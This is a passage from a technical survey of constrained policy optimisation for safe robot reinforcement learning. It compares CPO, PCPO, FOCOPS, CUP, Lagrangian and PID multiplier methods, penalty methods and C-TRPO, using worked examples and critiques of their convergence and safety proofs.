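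5. Shorten the step until the surrogate cost and the KL divergence, recomputed on the batch, satisfy their limits.
6. Discard the batch and repeat.

Step 3 avoids inverting the matrix H, which would take a lot of computation. The policy for Achiam and colleagues' simulated four-legged "ant" has about 4,500 parameters, so H has about 20 million entries. Step 3 instead uses the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of H with a vector and improves its answer over a few iterations. CPO runs this method twice per update, while TRPO runs it once.

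Step 5, the *backtracking line search*, corrects part of the error from the linear approximations. Suppose the surrogate cost in the example also contains a curved term, ½x₁², which the linear approximation omits. The step (0.8, −0.6) then raises the surrogate cost by 0.52 instead of 0.2. The halved step, (0.4, −0.3), raises it by 0.18, which fits within the slack. The line search therefore accepts the halved step, which achieves half the gain.

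If the old policy is feasible, a short enough step will usually pass. This safeguard fails if the old policy is infeasible. In the third row of the table, the full step ends exactly on the limit, so shortening it leaves the cost too high.

CPO recalculates ν from scratch at every update, so ν can jump from 0 to 4 between two updates if the cost rises sharply. A method that learns ν gradually may need many updates to make the same change.

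### Which premises of the proof CPO gives up

Each approximation removes or weakens a particular premise.

| What the proof assumes | What CPO does |
|---|---|
| Exact averages over states and actions | Averages over a finite batch |
| The best policy under the exact surrogates and KL divergence | Solves a problem with straight lines and a quadratic, then checks the step |
| An exact solution to that problem | Stops the conjugate gradient method after a few iterations |
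| True cost advantages | Uses advantages from a learned cost value function |
| A known bound ε_C on the change in any state | Limits the average KL divergence only |
| A policy in the trust region that meets the surrogate limit | Makes a recovery update if there is none |

Sampling error affects c most directly. If the cost estimated from a batch is 0.5 too low, CPO enforces a limit that is 0.5 too high, and a smaller trust region does not reduce this error. In the ant tasks, each batch contained 100,000 steps from episodes of up to 500 steps, or about 200 full episodes. If the cost of an episode had a standard deviation of 10, the estimated average would typically be wrong by about 0.7. That error would be tolerable in the ant's circle task, where the cost limit was 10, but it would exceed the limit of 0.2 in the gathering task.

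In simulations for *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) cut the data to 500 samples per update, 1% of the usual amount, and both return and cost fluctuated more.

Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, point out that CPO comes with no theory of the gap between the original problem and its linear approximation. The line search partly answers this objection because it evaluates the surrogates themselves, but it cannot detect the difference between the surrogate and the true cost.

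Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues also ran CPO without the line search, at δ = 0.01. The return varied more between runs, but the policies reached their limits slightly sooner. They concluded that the line search makes training more cautious and expected its effect to be small if δ were smaller.

An inaccurate conjugate gradient solution can do more damage. In a simulated traffic-light task, Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues found that their constrained method violated the limit more than TRPO, which ignores the limit. They traced the problem to H, whose curvature was far larger in some directions than in others. Ten iterations were too few to find H⁻¹b accurately, so the correction for cost pointed the wrong way. With 20 iterations, the error and the violations both fell. CPO computes the same vector, so an engineer using either method would do well to measure this error instead of relying on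 a default number of iterations.

Learned cost values introduce a bias that more data alone may not remove. CPO uses *generalised advantage estimation* (GAE), which combines recorded costs with predictions from the cost value function in a mixture controlled by a setting between 0 and 1. At 1, the estimate adds up the recorded costs to the end of the episode, and lower settings rely more on the predictions. For the ant and the humanoid, Achiam and colleagues had to choose a setting below 1 for costs, because at 1 CPO greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient and took unsafe steps.

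The two-parameter example suggests why an overestimate can be unsafe. Suppose the cost is 1 above the limit and CPO estimates b as (2, 2) instead of (1, 1). It then calculates that the two parameters need to fall by a total of 0.5, when they need to fall by 1, so the update removes only half of the excess. The line search does not detect this error because it uses the same biased advantages.

CPO does not measure or control ε_C, so an engineer cannot calculate the bound for a particular update, even if every other premise holds.

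The cost bound may not apply even to the first update, because a randomly initialised network may not satisfy the constraints. Achiam and colleagues give no separate bound for the recovery update. They add a safety buffer through cost shaping to absorb some of these errors.

The proof also depends on discounting, which suits a robot that performs short tasks better than one that must operate for months. As γ approaches 1, the factor 1/(1−γ)² grows without limit. Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024), in *ACPO*, derive a replacement bound for limits on the long-run average cost per step. Their bound contains a constant that measures how slowly the robot's distribution of states settles after a disturbance, so it distinguishes a robot that recovers quickly from one that does not. However, the constant is a maximum over all policies, which nobody can compute for a realistic robot. The result also requires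 that every policy can eventually reach every state from every other, which excludes a robot that can fall off a ledge and never get back.

### Projecting back to the limit

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues wanted to avoid recovery updates that sacrifice all progress on the task. Their method, Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO), takes an ordinary TRPO step, then moves to the closest policy that satisfies the linearised cost limit. If the TRPO step already satisfies the limit, PCPO leaves it unchanged.

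With the cost starting 0.2 below the limit in the two-parameter example, the TRPO step to (1, 0) exceeds the limit by 0.8. Moving straight back to the limit gives (0.6, −0.4), which is short of the trust region's boundary and raises the return by 0.6, compared with 0.8 for CPO. CPO always does at least as well as this correction in such a case, because it finds the best feasible step.

PCPO's advantage appears when the cost starts 1.5 above the limit. Its projected step, (−0.25, −1.25), brings the predicted cost exactly to the limit and reduces the return by only 0.25, compared with 0.71 for the recovery update. PCPO achieves this by leaving the trust region, with a step of length 1.27 and an approximate KL divergence of 0.81, above the trust region's limit of 0.5. PCPO can always find a step because its projection has no trust-region constraint.

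CPO can return to its limit in one update from two violations in the table above, although Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues describe it as infeasible whenever the current policy violates the limit. How often CPO needs a recovery update depends on δ. Yang and colleagues' main experiments used δ = 0.0001 for every method, 100 times smaller than in Achiam and colleagues' work. This makes the largest cost reduction that CPO can plan in one update ten times smaller, so much smaller violations require recovery updates.

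PCPO has its own worst-case guarantee. For a feasible starting policy, the bounds on return and cost are the same as CPO's. The projection cannot carry the policy further from the old one than the TRPO step did, so the average KL divergence stays within δ. For an infeasible policy, the bounds replace δ with

δ + c²/(2bᵀH⁻¹b).

In the example with an excess of 1.5, this expression is 1.06 instead of 0.5, and the error term in the cost bound grows by about 46% if ε_C stays the same.

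The proof relies on several conditions:

- PCPO measures the distance in the projection by KL divergence. An alternative version, which uses the ordinary straight-line distance between parameters (the L² norm), has no such guarantee.
- The set of policies that satisfy the surrogate limit is closed and convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its members. This holds if the robot may use any policy at all, but the policies that one neural network can represent do not generally form a convex set.
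- The step size δ is small enough to treat the KL divergence as symmetric.
- For an infeasible start, the violation is small enough for a quadratic approximation to be accurate.

The last condition restricts the guarantee for policies far above the cost limit, where PCPO differs most from CPO. The proof of the return bound also has a gap for these policies. It drops the change in surrogate return because that change supposedly cannot be negative. This is true when the starting policy is feasible, but in the example, starting from an excess of 1.5 gives a change of −0.25. The published proof therefore does not establish the return bound for infeasible policies, although the cost bound is unaffected.

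In practice, PCPO uses the same linear and quadratic approximations and conjugate gradient method as CPO. It has no line search, so if the surrogate cost in the example contains the extra term ½x₁², PCPO accepts the step to (0.6, −0.4) even though it ends 0.18 above the limit. The printed projection formula also omits the factor 1/(1−γ) from the predicted change in cost. The proof includes this factor, which is 200 at γ = 0.995.

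The choice of distance affects where training ends. With the KL projection, PCPO can stop on the limit only where g and b point in the same direction, so that no small step raises the return without also raising the cost. With the L² projection, it stops where H⁻¹g and b point in the same direction, and a better feasible policy may exist nearby. The L² version can still do better on some problems. In a two-variable example by Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, it escaped a poor solution where the KL version stopped.

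The convergence theorem assumes a smooth objective and a convex constraint set. For the KL version to improve at every step, the smallest eigenvalue of H must also exceed a threshold, but in neural networks that eigenvalue is often close to zero.

### First-order alternatives

Other researchers have removed the quadratic approximation and the conjugate gradient method. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, begin with a policy that need not be a neural network. Their method, FOCOPS, uses the fact that the exact CPO problem then has a simple solution if the current policy is feasible:

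π*(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) · exp( (A(s, a) − νA_C(s, a)) / λ ).

Suppose the hopper chooses between a hard and a gentle push with equal probability. The hard push has an advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 1, and the gentle push has −2 and −1. With λ = 2 and ν = 1, the formula gives the hard push a probability of 73%. Raising ν to 3 reduces it to 27%.

A robot cannot run π* directly, because normalising the probabilities requires a sum or integral over all actions in every state. FOCOPS therefore trains the network to imitate π*, using ordinary gradient steps on minibatches. CPO's cost bound applies to π* but does not cover the network's error in imitating it.

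The working version departs further from the theory because solving for λ and ν exactly is impractical. Zhang and colleagues keep λ fixed at a tuned value, and they raise ν when the measured cost exceeds the limit and lower it when the cost is below the limit. Because a fixed λ no longer guarantees that the new policy stays in the trust region, FOCOPS leaves a sampled state out of the gradient once the KL divergence there exceeds δ. As with PPO's clipping, updates for other states can still change the policy at that state. FOCOPS avoids CPO's errors from the quadratic approximation and conjugate gradients, but adds errors from imitation and the approximate multipliers.

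Constrained Update Projection (CUP), by Yang, Ji and colleagues, keeps PCPO's order of improvement followed by projection. It first maximises the surrogate return minus a penalty, α times the square root of the average KL divergence. It then looks for the closest policy that satisfies

surrogate cost + β√(average KL) ≤ d.

The added term acts as a margin that widens as the policy changes. The stricter update that Achiam and colleagues rejected as too slow had the same two penalties, with coefficients large enough to guarantee safety. In CUP, the designer chooses the coefficients α and β. CUP solves the projection by alternating gradient steps on the network and on ν.

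An earlier preprint, *CUP* (2022), classifies CPO and PCPO as convex implementations, and FOCOPS and CUP as non-convex ones. *CSPO* (2026) describes CUP as projecting onto a linearised feasible set, but the 2022 algorithm evaluates the surrogate cost with the full probability ratios and does not linearise it.

CUP's main theoretical contribution is to extend the performance bound to GAE, the advantage estimator that nearly all of these methods use in practice. CPO's bound is the special case in which GAE's λ parameter is 0. For any higher λ, the bound has an extra error term that grows in proportion to the number of states. A robot with continuous positions and velocities has infinitely many states, so the bound gives no information about it.

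The guarantee for the complete CUP update has a more basic problem. As printed, it allows an excess over the cost limit proportional to β, and therefore no excess when β is 0. This cannot hold in general, because at β = 0 the constraint reduces to a plain surrogate limit like CPO's, which a policy can meet while its true cost is over the limit. The leaning hopper in the earlier example met such a limit with an estimated cost of 5 but had a true cost of 9.

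FOCOPS and CUP are easier to program than CPO and need less computation per update. Unlike CPO, both carry ν over from one update to the next, so the policy can remain above its limit while ν is still rising.

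## Constrained PPO with multipliers and penalties, and its convergence proofs

Ordinary PPO can use a gradually adjusted Lagrange multiplier, as FOCOPS and CUP do, but without a projection or imitation step. Ray, Achiam and Amodei tested this combination as PPO-Lagrangian in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), along with its TRPO counterpart, TRPO-Lagrangian. PPO-Lagrangian has become a standard baseline because it is simple. Most proofs about such methods concern where training ends and do not bound the constraint cost of the policies produced during training.

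### How PPO-Lagrangian works

The method moves the cost limit into the objective:

max over π of min over ν ≥ 0 of [ J(π) − ν(J_C(π) − d) ].

If a policy is infeasible, a large enough ν makes the bracket as negative as one likes, so the best policy under this objective must be feasible. PPO-Lagrangian approaches the solution by small alternating steps:

1. Run the current policy and average the cost per episode, J_C.
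2. Update the multiplier: ν ← max(0, ν + α(J_C − d)), where α is a learning rate.
3. Combine the two advantages of each action: A_ν = (A − νA_C)/(1 + ν).
4. Maximise PPO's clipped objective with A_ν in place of A.

The division by 1 + ν comes from *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020), which uses it to keep policy steps from growing with ν. TRPO-Lagrangian puts the combined advantage into TRPO's surrogate instead.

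Suppose a hard push by the hopper has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 2. At ν = 0 its combined advantage is 2, so PPO makes the push more likely. At ν = 1 the combined advantage is 0, and at ν = 3 it is −1.

Stooke and colleagues clip the reward and cost terms separately, so the objective can still have a gradient outside the clipping interval. At ν = 0.5, and ignoring the division, the hard push has a combined advantage of 1. Clipping the combined term leaves the objective flat at 1.2 once the probability ratio passes 1.2. With separate clipping, the reward term stops at 2.4 while the cost term keeps growing, so the objective falls from 1.2 to 0.9 as the ratio rises from 1.2 to 1.5, and the gradient pushes the ratio back down.

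The multiplier responds to measured costs, so it can compensate for biased cost advantages. If the learned advantages are half their true size, ν keeps rising until the measured cost falls. CPO does not carry a multiplier over from one update to the next, so it cannot correct for the bias in this way. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's failure to meet the limit on nearly all their tasks to approximation errors, and found that the Lagrangian methods roughly met it despite similar errors.

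### Why the cost overshoots and oscillates

Let α = 0.05, and suppose the first three batches exceed the limit by 20, 20 and 10, and the fourth is 5 below it. The multiplier ν starts at 0 and becomes 1, 2, 2.5 and 2.25. The policy is feasible by the fourth batch, but ν has fallen only 10% from its peak because it is a running sum of past excesses and comes down only as slack accumulates. At ν = 2.25 the hard push has a combined advantage of −0.77, so PPO keeps making the robot more cautious than the limit requires.

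These four numbers fit a simple model in which each policy update changes the cost by 10(1 − ν). Without a penalty (ν = 0), maximising reward raises the cost by 10 at every update, and at ν = 1 the penalty cancels this increase. The table continues the run under this model and shows a second run that adds a proportional term to the multiplier.

| Batch | Excess, PPO-Lagrangian | ν | Excess, with proportional term | ν |
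|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20 | 1 | +20 | 2 |
| 2 | +20 | 2 | +10 | 2 |
| 3 | +10 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | −5 | 2.25 | −5 | 1 |
| 5 | −17.5 | 1.38 | −5 | 0.75 |
| 6 | −21.3 | 0.31 | −2.5 | 0.75 |
| 7 | −14.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 8 | −4.4 | 0 | +1.3 | 1 |
| 9 | +5.6 | 0.28 | +1.3 | 1.06 |
| 10 | +12.8 | 0.92 | +0.6 | 1.06 |
| 11 | +13.6 | 1.60 | 0 | 1.03 |
| 12 | +7.6 | 1.98 | −0.3 | 1 |

Under PPO-Lagrangian, the cost stays below the limit long enough for the multiplier ν to fall to 0. The robot then faces no penalty for cost, and the cost rises above the limit again. In this model, the oscillations continue indefinitely.

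Control engineers call a correction that depends only on accumulated error *integral control*, and they know that it tends to overshoot and oscillate. Stooke and colleagues show that the policy parameters and the multiplier together behave like an oscillator, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. They saw overshoot or oscillation in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried. Raising the multiplier's learning rate made the oscillations shorter and smaller, and eventually removed them. But at a rate of 0.1, the multiplier jumped between its extremes in response to noise, and the final return fell.

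The multiplier also falls more slowly than it rises. Cost cannot be negative, so with a limit of 25, J_C is at most 25 below the limit, and ν can fall by at most 1.25 per update at α = 0.05. A robot that violates its constraint on all 1,000 steps of every episode raises ν by nearly 49 per update. A hard constraint requires a limit of zero, so J_C − d is never negative and ν can never fall. The final penalty then reflects every violation since the start of training, including those of the untrained policy, however safe the robot has since become.

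### Proportional and derivative control

Stooke and colleagues replace the multiplier update by a PID controller, which adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral one:

ν = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂).

Here Δ = J_C − d is the current excess, I is the running sum of excesses, held at zero or above, and ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous batch, or zero if the cost fell. Setting K_P and K_D to zero reduces the method to PPO-Lagrangian. The proportional term responds immediately to a violation and disappears when the violation ends. The derivative term responds to a rising cost while the policy is still feasible.

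The right-hand columns of the table use K_P = K_I = 0.05. The total excess above the limit over the 12 batches is about 33, compared with 90 for PPO-Lagrangian. With a limit of zero, the proportional term still shrinks as violations become rarer, but the integral term only grows.

On a task in which a simulated four-legged robot presses buttons, proportional control damped the oscillations at all four cost limits from 50 to 200, and derivative control removed the remaining overshoot. The controller also worked over a wide range of K_I. However, *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. On its Car Goal task, PID control had a slightly lower average cost during training than TRPO-Lagrangian (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th percentile cost (83 against 64).

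Part of the tuning difficulty comes from the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the right multiplier is also 10 times larger, and a controller with the same settings takes far longer to reach it. Stooke and colleagues rescale the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient, which made training nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

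### Barriers and fixed penalties

A second group of methods has no memory of past violations and makes the weight on cost depend on the current excess alone.

Interior-point policy optimisation (IPO) adds the standard logarithmic barrier (1/t)·log(d − J_C) to the objective. Its slope gives the cost an effective weight of 1/(t·(d − J_C)), which grows without bound as the slack, d − J_C, approaches zero. With t = 20, the weight is 0.005 at a slack of 10 and 5 at a slack of 0.01. Training therefore settles slightly inside the limit, at a slack of 1/t if the right multiplier is 1. The barrier is undefined for an infeasible policy, so IPO needs a feasible start. Stooke and colleagues point out that random initialisation and noisy cost estimates can both violate this requirement.

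Penalised proximal policy optimisation (P3O) subtracts κ·max(0, surrogate cost − d) from the objective. This penalty is *exact*, meaning that a finite weight κ can give the same solution as the constrained problem. For this, κ must be at least as large as the optimal multiplier, which is not known in advance. In the model behind the table, that multiplier is 1. With κ = 0.5, the cost keeps rising by 5 per update even above the limit. With κ = 2, the cost rises by 10 when the policy is feasible and falls by 10 when it is not, so it oscillates around the limit. A larger κ reduces the risk that the cost keeps rising above the limit, but makes the oscillation worse.

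Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, smooth out this jump. Their method, IP3O, penalises κ·CELU(x), where x is the surrogate cost minus d and

CELU(x) = x for x ≥ 0, and a·(exp(x/a) − 1) for x < 0.

The weight on cost is κ above the limit, as in P3O, and κ·exp(x/a) below it. A feasible policy therefore still gains a little by lowering its cost, but the incentive fades as slack grows. With a = 1, the weight is 37% of κ at a slack of 1 and 5% at a slack of 3. Hazra and colleagues present this as a fix for penalties that start only after a violation. They include IPO among these penalties, although its logarithmic barrier acts only before a violation.

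The smoothing makes the penalty inexact. Suppose each extra unit of cost brings one extra unit of return, so the optimal multiplier is 1, and let κ = 2. The marginal penalty then equals the marginal return where 2·exp(x/a) = 1, which is 0.69a below the cost limit. The method's first theorem, that it converges to a solution of the constrained surrogate problem for every κ at or above the largest optimal multiplier, therefore cannot hold in general. A second theorem bounds the error, and the bound includes a term that grows with both κ and a. A policy that stays below its cost limit is safe but gives up some return, so IP3O in effect has its own small safety buffer.

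### PPO-EAL

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, combine a multiplier with a penalty. With φ_i = J_C,i − d_i for each cost, their objective is

J(π) − Σᵢ νᵢφᵢ − (β/2)·Σᵢ max(0, φᵢ)².

When cost exceeds the limit by φ, its effective weight is ν + βφ. The quadratic term works like proportional control, and the multiplier ν supplies whatever weight is still needed when the excess reaches zero. A purely quadratic penalty would need an infinite β to supply that weight.

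A variant changes the multiplier update to

ν ← max(0, ν + αφ + k_d(J_C − J_C,old)).

Ding and colleagues call the new term momentum and describe it as derivative-type. Over many updates, however, the intermediate costs cancel, and the terms sum to k_d times the difference between the latest cost and the first. The term is therefore proportional control, unless ν hits zero along the way. Stooke and colleagues had derived the same rule for continuous time in 2020.

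The policy update printed in the paper does not match the objective. It squares the clipped cost surrogate, built from normalised cost advantages, instead of the excess φ. That surrogate is zero at the start of every update, whatever the policy's cost, so the printed penalty discourages any rise in cost, even far below the limit, and does not push an infeasible policy back within the limit. IP3O avoids this by including J_C − d in its penalty.

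The exactness theorem has a separate problem. According to the theorem, for a large enough β and any multipliers close to the optimal ones, every feasible stationary point of the objective is a *KKT point* of the constrained problem. At a KKT point, the policy meets all the limits, a weighted sum of the cost gradients balances the return gradient, and only costs exactly at their limits have positive weights. Consider a policy with one parameter x, a return of 2x − ½x², a cost of x and a limit of 1. The best feasible choice is x = 1, with an optimal multiplier of 1. If the multiplier ν is 1.1, the PPO-EAL objective peaks at x = 0.9 for every β, because the penalty is zero there. That point is feasible and stationary, but it is not a KKT point, because increasing x to 1 would raise the return and still meet the limit.

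The error arises because the proof adds a slack variable to turn the limit into an equation, then eliminates that variable only from the quadratic term, although it also appears in the term with ν. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2024) eliminate it from both terms in *e-COP*, a method for episodes of fixed length. This replaces the two terms with (β/2)·max(0, φ + ν/β)², up to a constant, a penalty that begins to act when the cost is still ν/β below the limit. In the example, with β = 9, it moves the peak from 0.9 to 0.99. PPO-EAL reaches the right point only if ν converges to exactly the right value.

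The theorem requires a large β, but in practice Ding and colleagues set β equal to the multiplier's learning rate, and they found that much larger values led to violations.

### Zero duality gap

A Lagrangian method searches over multipliers as well as policies, which is justified only if it gives the same answer as searching the feasible policies directly. For a multiplier ν ≥ 0, let D(ν) be the highest value of J(π) − ν(J_C(π) − d) over all policies. D(ν) is never below the best feasible return. The difference between the minimum of D(ν) and the best feasible return is the *duality gap*, which is often positive in non-convex problems.

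Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that a CMDP has zero duality gap. Returns and costs are linear functions of how often the robot visits each state and takes each action there, even though they are complicated functions of the policy. The set of achievable visit frequencies is convex, so for any two policies there is a third whose return and cost both lie halfway between theirs.

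Suppose a fast gait has a return of 100 and a cost of 50, a slow gait has a return of 40 and a cost of 0, and the cost limit is 25. The best feasible policy mixes the two equally, for a return of 70. With the multiplier ν = 1.2, the fast gait scores 100 − 1.2 × 25 = 70 and the slow gait scores 40 + 1.2 × 25 = 70, so the dual value is also 70 and the duality gap is zero.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from the theorem that constrained learning is no harder than ordinary learning, apart from finding the right multipliers. In the gait example, even an algorithm given the right multiplier, ν = 1.2, can return a policy with twice the allowed cost, because the fast gait, the slow gait and every mixture of them score 70 at that value. Just below 1.2 the fast gait scores higher, and just above it the slow gait does, so a training run that adjusts ν can keep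 switching between them.

The theorem assumes bounded rewards and costs, and it allows any stochastic policy. Paternain and colleagues extend it to neural networks, with an error that depends on how closely the network can approximate an arbitrary policy. If the action probabilities differ by a total of at most 0.01 in every state, their bound on the difference in visit frequencies at γ = 0.99 is 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, half the largest possible difference.

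The theorem also requires *Slater's condition*, which holds if at least one policy has a cost return strictly below the limit. A hard constraint sets the limit to zero, and no policy can have a cost below zero, so the condition fails for every hard constraint. The theory of Lagrangian methods therefore does not cover hard constraints, where the multiplier can only rise.

### Convergence in the limit

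A zero duality gap does not show that training finds the solution. The usual convergence proofs also require separate *time scales*. The step sizes of the policy and the multiplier both shrink, but the multiplier's shrink faster, so the policy has time to become nearly optimal for each value of ν. For example, if the policy's step size falls as k^(−0.6) and the multiplier's as 1/k, where k counts the updates, the ratio between them grows 25-fold over 3,000 updates.

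This arrangement makes training less safe. Stooke and colleagues note that a slow multiplier allows many infeasible policies before the penalty takes full effect. Their PID controller succeeds by changing ν quickly, so the convergence proofs do not cover it, and they leave its theory to future work.

Ding and colleagues prove convergence for PPO-EAL along these lines. Their assumptions are:

- Returns and costs have gradients that do not change too fast, and some feasible policy exists.
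- The step sizes satisfy the two-time-scale conditions.
- Gradient estimates have no systematic error apart from a bounded bias due to PPO's clipping and advantage estimates.
- Projections keep the policy parameters and multipliers within bounded sets.
- Every *limit set* of the idealised training dynamics consists of feasible stationary points at which only costs exactly at their limits have positive multipliers.

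The result depends mostly on the final assumption. A limit set is, roughly, a collection of policies and multipliers among which training can continue for ever. It may be a single point where training stops or a cycle that training repeats. The other assumptions establish that training approaches some limit set, to within an error proportional to PPO's bias, but not that this set is safe.

One familiar kind of unsafe limit set is the endless oscillation in the table above, which visits infeasible policies on every cycle. Another is an infeasible policy from which no small change lowers the cost, with ν stuck at the projection's upper bound. The assumption rules out both, so the theorem assumes that the limit is feasible. Proving this would require showing that the quadratic penalty damps the cycles, as Ding and colleagues claim.

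Their extension of the argument to the momentum rule also does not match the algorithm. It multiplies the momentum term by the multiplier's shrinking step size, so the term eventually becomes negligible, whereas the algorithm's stated rule uses a fixed gain k_d. Even if every assumption holds, the theorem describes training that runs forever and gives no convergence rate, so it does not bound the cost of any policy during training or of the policy after 3,000 updates.

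### Guarantees for the last policy

Many older results with explicit rates bound an *average* over all the policies that training produces. If half of these policies have a cost of 50 and half have a cost of 0, the average meets a limit of 25, but the policy an engineer installs on a robot may have a cost of 50. A *last-iterate* guarantee applies to the final policy.

Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trace how last-iterate guarantees developed in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*. In 2023, Dongsheng Ding's group proved such a guarantee for problems in which the algorithm is given the exact CMDP. Later proofs cover general parametrised policies, but assume that estimated gradients always lead towards the global optimum. Others deal with exploration, but require a table of all states and a learned model of the transitions.

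Tran and colleagues handle exploration without a transition model. They reward randomness in the policy and let the multiplier decay. In the notation used here, with τ as the strength of both changes, their multiplier update is

ν ← (1 − ατ)ν + α(J_C − d),

with ν kept between zero and a fixed maximum. The decay damps oscillations, and it allows ν to fall even when the limit is zero. In return, training settles where J_C − d = τν, slightly above the limit. With τ = 0.1 and ν = 2, the excess is 0.2, so a more accurate solution requires a smaller τ and slower training.

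For problems small enough to tabulate, one convergence analysis reduces the number of episodes needed from roughly the 14th power of the inverse error to the sixth. Halving the error then takes about 64 times as many episodes instead of 16,384. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a simple log-linear policy, and accurate value estimates that err on the optimistic side. PPO with a neural network is not designed to satisfy any of these conditions. The accompanying experiment uses a small synthetic problem.

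They also need Slater's condition to hold with a known margin ξ, meaning that some policy stays below the limit by at least ξ. With rewards of at most 1 per step, the optimal multipliers then sum to at most H/ξ for an episode of H steps. If a robot can avoid all violations for 1,000 steps, ξ can be as large as the limit itself, so the bound is 40 for a limit of 25 and 10,000 for a limit of 0.1. With a limit of zero, there is no margin and therefore no bound.

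## Trust regions reshaped by the cost limit

CPO ignores the cost limit until its step would cross it. Its update is then calculated to land exactly on the limit, so a small error in the estimated cost can make the policy infeasible. *Embedding Safety into RL*, by Milosevic and colleagues, presents Constrained Trust Region Policy Optimization (C-TRPO), which increasingly restricts steps that raise cost as the policy approaches the limit. Central Path PPO applies the same idea with PPO's simpler updates. Both methods need some slack below the limit, and a hard constraint leaves none. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong designed Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO) for hard constraints.

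### A barrier inside the trust region

TRPO and CPO require the average KL divergence to stay within δ. C-TRPO adds a barrier term B to the divergence and limits the sum:

average KL + β·B(u) ≤ δ.

Here u is the change in cost that the surrogate predicts, and β sets the weight of the barrier. Let m = d − J_C(π_old) be the current slack. Then

B(u) = φ(m − u) − φ(m) + φ′(m)·u,

where φ is a convex function whose slope falls to −∞ as its argument approaches zero. (The paper prints +∞, but the slopes of both its examples, −log x and x log x, go to −∞.) B measures how far φ lies above its tangent line at the current slack. In their experiments, Milosevic and colleagues use φ(x) = x log x, which gives

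B(u) = u − (m − u)·log(m/(m − u)).

Raising the cost by 0.1 makes B about 0.031 when the slack is 0.2, but only 0.0025 when the slack is 2. The larger slack therefore leaves far more of the budget δ for changing the policy.

B and its slope are both zero at u = 0, so the barrier slows movement towards the limit without pushing the policy away from it. IPO adds its barrier to the objective, which does push the policy away. C-TRPO leaves the objective unchanged, so its barrier does not shift the best feasible policy.

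The working algorithm makes the same approximations as TRPO. In the quadratic one, the barrier adds one term to the curvature matrix:

H_C = H + β·φ″(m)·bbᵀ.

For φ(x) = x log x, φ″(m) is 1/m, so the extra curvature grows as the slack shrinks. C-TRPO then takes an ordinary TRPO step with H_C in place of H. It needs no multiplier for the cost limit, and Milosevic and colleagues report that it takes no more computation than CPO.

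In the two-parameter example with a slack of 0.2 and β = 1, the barrier adds 5 to every entry of H. C-TRPO's step is then (0.74, −0.62), which raises the return by 0.74 and uses 0.12 of the slack. CPO's step raises the return by 0.8 and uses all 0.2. C-TRPO therefore gains 0.06 less return than CPO but leaves 0.08 of slack to absorb errors.

| Slack before the update | CPO: gain in return | CPO: rise in cost | C-TRPO: gain in return | C-TRPO: rise in cost |
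|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.014 |

With a slack of 1.5, no step in the trust region can reach the cost limit, yet C-TRPO loses 15% of the possible gain.

These are the steps before the line search. At a slack of 0.2, the true barrier is slightly larger than its quadratic approximation, so the full step has a total divergence of 0.51, which exceeds the limit of δ = 0.5, and the line search rejects it. If the line search shortens steps by a factor of 0.8, the accepted step raises the return by 0.59 and the cost by 0.10.

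### Choosing β and recovering from violations

Raising β to 10 turns the step to (0.71, −0.70), almost parallel to the limit, with a cost increase of only 0.014. Milosevic and colleagues prove that the C-TRPO update approaches CPO's as β approaches zero, provided the surrogate problem is solved exactly. In the quadratic version, however, H_C approaches H, and the proposed step approaches TRPO's (1, 0). The line search then shortens this step to about (0.17, 0), for a gain of 0.17 instead of CPO's 0.8. A very small β can therefore make the practical algorithm slow as well as less cautious.

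The right β also depends on the units of cost. Multiplying every cost and the limit by 10 multiplies the x log x barrier by 10, which has the same effect as raising β tenfold. The logarithmic barrier, φ(x) = −log x, does not have this problem because it depends only on the fraction of the slack that a step uses. Milosevic and colleagues recommend β = 1 and use it for all their tasks.

Estimation errors can still make the policy infeasible, and it may also start out that way. The barrier is then undefined, so C-TRPO uses CPO's recovery update. If C-TRPO resumed normal updates as soon as the cost fell to the limit, it would have almost no slack, and Milosevic and colleagues found that it could get stuck there. They therefore add *hysteresis*, which continues recovery until the cost falls to a set fraction of the limit, 80% in their experiments. With a limit of 25, recovery starts above 25 and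 ends at 20.

### What the C-TRPO theorems cover

The exact version of C-TRPO would use the true cost of each candidate policy. Its barrier becomes infinite at the cost limit, so every policy in the trust region is feasible, however large δ is. No algorithm can compute this trust region, because a candidate's true cost is unknown in advance.

The surrogate barrier is weaker in two ways. First, it uses the predicted cost, which can be wrong. With a limit of 6, it would admit the leaning hopper from the earlier example, whose estimated cost was 5 but whose true cost was 9. Second, it swaps the roles of the old and new policies in the divergence, so the x log x barrier reaches only m at the limit instead of becoming infinite. With a slack of m = 0.2, a policy exactly on the limit uses 0.2 of the total budget of 0.5. Milosevic and colleagues rule out policies predicted to exceed the limit by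 defining the barrier as infinite beyond it.

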